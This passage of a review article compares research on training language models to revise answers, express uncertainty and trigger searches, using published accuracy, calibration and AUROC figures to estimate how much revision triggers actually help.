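| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

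S²R shows that this kind of training can work on small open models with a few thousand examples and about 10,000 problems for reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 30-point gain probably has little to do with self-correction. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen's instruction-trained version scores 83.2%. Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from a larger reasoning model gave 80.2%.

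Ma and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the repair rate and lowered the damage rate. Their accuracy scores don't separate these effects from better first attempts, and they didn't compare revising based on the model's verdicts with revising every answer.

They compared two ways of checking. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it caught 56.7% of wrong answers and rejected 8.8% of right ones. When it examined the answer without re-solving the problem, it caught 68.0% but rejected 17.2%. They chose the second method because it was less biased towards accepting answers. If 80% of first answers are right, the second method is better by the net-gain formula only when the repair rate is at least three times the damage rate.

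### Training the decision to revise

In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) train a model to end each answer with either a stop marker or a marker that starts a revision. In the first stage of training, the model learns to prefer stopping after a right answer and revising after a wrong one. In the second, it also learns to follow a wrong answer with a correct solution. The probability of the stop marker serves as a confidence score that needs no extra generation.

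Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.1% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.1% with ReVISE. Another method, which also trained the model on its own correct solutions but involved no revision, reached 26.2%. So about four of the six points gained did not require revision, which leaves about two for deciding whether to revise and for the revision itself.

The researchers also tested the trained model without revision, either stopping it at the revision marker and keeping its first answer or replacing the revision with a fresh attempt. ReVISE scored higher than both versions on GSM8K and MATH, so revision improved on the trained model's own first answers. The comparison with fresh attempts is less clear, because those used random sampling and the revisions did not.

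Lee and colleagues didn't test revising every answer, so their results don't show whether choosing when to revise raised accuracy. The stop marker had a respectable AUROC of 0.76, but fewer than three in ten of the model's first answers were right, so a trigger had little damage to prevent. Revising every answer would raise accuracy unless the damage rate was more than about 2.6 times the repair rate.

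ReVISE also uses confidence when it samples several answers. It adds up the confidence for each answer instead of counting votes. If two samples give 12 with a confidence of 0.3 each and one gives 15 with 0.9, the system picks 15. With eight samples on GSM8K, weighted voting scored 33.9% and ordinary voting 33.2%, a difference of about nine questions.

### Training a model to express doubt

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model. One states its confidence after answering. The other writes a marker of uncertainty while reasoning, when a search could still change the answer.

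They trained both versions by reinforcement learning. For a stated confidence of p, the reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. The marker version uses these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is x, the expected reward is 7x − 2 without the marker and 3.5x with it. The expected reward is therefore higher with the marker whenever x is below about 57%.

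For stated confidence, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 after training, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The marker version's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most of this gain may come from formatting. The program read answers from a required final line, which only 58.9% of replies contained before training and 99.9% contained afterwards. Among replies with that line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

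Training also did little to make errors easier to detect. The marker version's trigger caught 88% of wrong answers, with a false alarm rate of about 25%. A probe on the untrained model caught 86%, with a false alarm rate of about 28%. The comparison is rough because the two models gave different answers.

The researchers then let each signal trigger one search and had the model answer again. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on 2,500 questions from five datasets.

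| Policy | Correct | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Stated confidence, untrained | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Stated confidence, trained | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Marker, untrained | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Marker, trained | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Acting on the trained signals seems to have improved answers. In a separate test on the same five datasets, the confidence-trained model scored 27.4% without searching, about 14 points lower than with triggered searches.

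However, better timing can't easily explain the whole lead over always searching. On Natural Questions, never searching scored 29.2% and always searching 25.4%, but the confidence-trained model scored 52.4% after searching for only a quarter of the questions. Better timing alone could raise the score from 29.2% to 52.4% only if almost every search turned a wrong answer into a right one. The trained model was probably also better at answering or at using the documents. It's unclear from the results which model was used for the two fixed policies, so the effect of the trigger can't be separated from the effect of training.

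### Better confidence without better answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the same confidence reward a year earlier. They write it as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is:

2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a wrong answer just because it can predict the failure.

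The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The HotpotQA questions came with passages, some of which lacked the necessary facts.

| Task and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
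| Mathematics, correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model's confidence scores improved greatly, but its accuracy didn't. This is unsurprising, because the model states its confidence after it has answered. The score can raise accuracy only if the system uses it. When Damani and colleagues weighted votes by this score, the method beat ordinary majority voting on average across seven datasets.

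Better calibration doesn't always give a better trigger for revision. On HotpotQA, the answer token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of the calibrated confidence. On six datasets not used in training, the calibrated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

### How often do reasoning models correct themselves?

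Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long solution before they answer, and they often write "Wait" and recheck the result along the way. They may therefore have revised an answer several times before an outside trigger is applied.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied these revisions in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each point where a solution reached a possible final answer. The researchers treated the text between two such points as a reflection and checked whether the answer changed. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% of them correct.

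Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% of all reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Most reflections followed answers that were already right, so this figure is not the share of wrong answers that were corrected. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

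These counts leave out mistakes that a model fixes before it reaches its first possible answer. They also don't show that later reflections are useless. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a classifier that read the question and allowed more reflection on problems likely to need it. Accuracy rose to 81.8%, and the model still used 24.5% fewer tokens than it did without early stopping. The classifier works like a trigger for longer reasoning, but the researchers didn't compare it with giving the extra reflection to random questions.

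Reinforcement learning mostly improved the first answer in two models that Kang and colleagues examined before and after training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

They also fine-tuned two small models on solutions to about 6,000 problems, with successful corrections in anywhere from 0% to 100% of the solutions. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend. As in the fine-tuning tests by Kumar and colleagues, examples of correction didn't teach the models to correct more errors.

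### Inserted errors and natural errors

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found far more correction when they inserted the mistakes themselves. They placed an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of four models and let the models continue. In three models based on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but the final answer was still right in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH-500 cases. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error openly, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases.

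The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When their natural reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most 11% of cases (calculated from the published shares). A likely reason is that natural errors occur mostly on problems that are hard for the model, whereas researchers can insert an error into a problem it can solve. Tests with inserted errors may therefore greatly overstate how well a model corrects itself.

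Phan and colleagues also looked for the source of the silent corrections. They calculated the average difference between activations during final answers that had recovered from an inserted error and activations during ordinary right answers. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. So the difference affects correction, at least for this kind of error.

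The effect was small on ordinary problems. Changes on MATH-500 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on GSM8K, but it started at 57.7%, far below the 96% it reached in another of the paper's tests, so the gain may involve something other than reasoning. The researchers suggest that changing the activations at every step can make a model revise reasoning that was already right.

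There is little direct evidence on whether doubt comes before backtracking. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined the opening words of reflections by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was somewhat more uncertain at the start of reflections that merely confirmed its earlier reasoning than at the start of other reflections. If this holds more widely, doubt at the start of a reflection may indicate an unnecessary check instead of a mistake. That would fit d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that models' own changes of direction didn't become reliably helpful when the models were uncertain.

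### What could another triggered revision add?

A reasoning model's errors have often remained after several reflections, so asking it to reconsider once more may repair few of them. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time and another revision repairs 5% of its wrong answers, which is within the range Kang and colleagues measured in their fine-tuned models. Revising every answer would lower accuracy if it damaged more than 0.9% of the right ones. A perfect trigger, which would revise only the wrong answers, would add 0.75 points. A trigger that flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the rates used earlier, would add at most about half a point, and it would lower accuracy if revision damaged more than 3.1% of the right answers it flagged.

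The repair rate may be higher if the second pass differs from the reflections. Sun's second pass, which prompted DeepSeek's reasoning model to start afresh, gained 2.7 points over never revising. A search or a test result could also help correct errors that the model keeps confirming.
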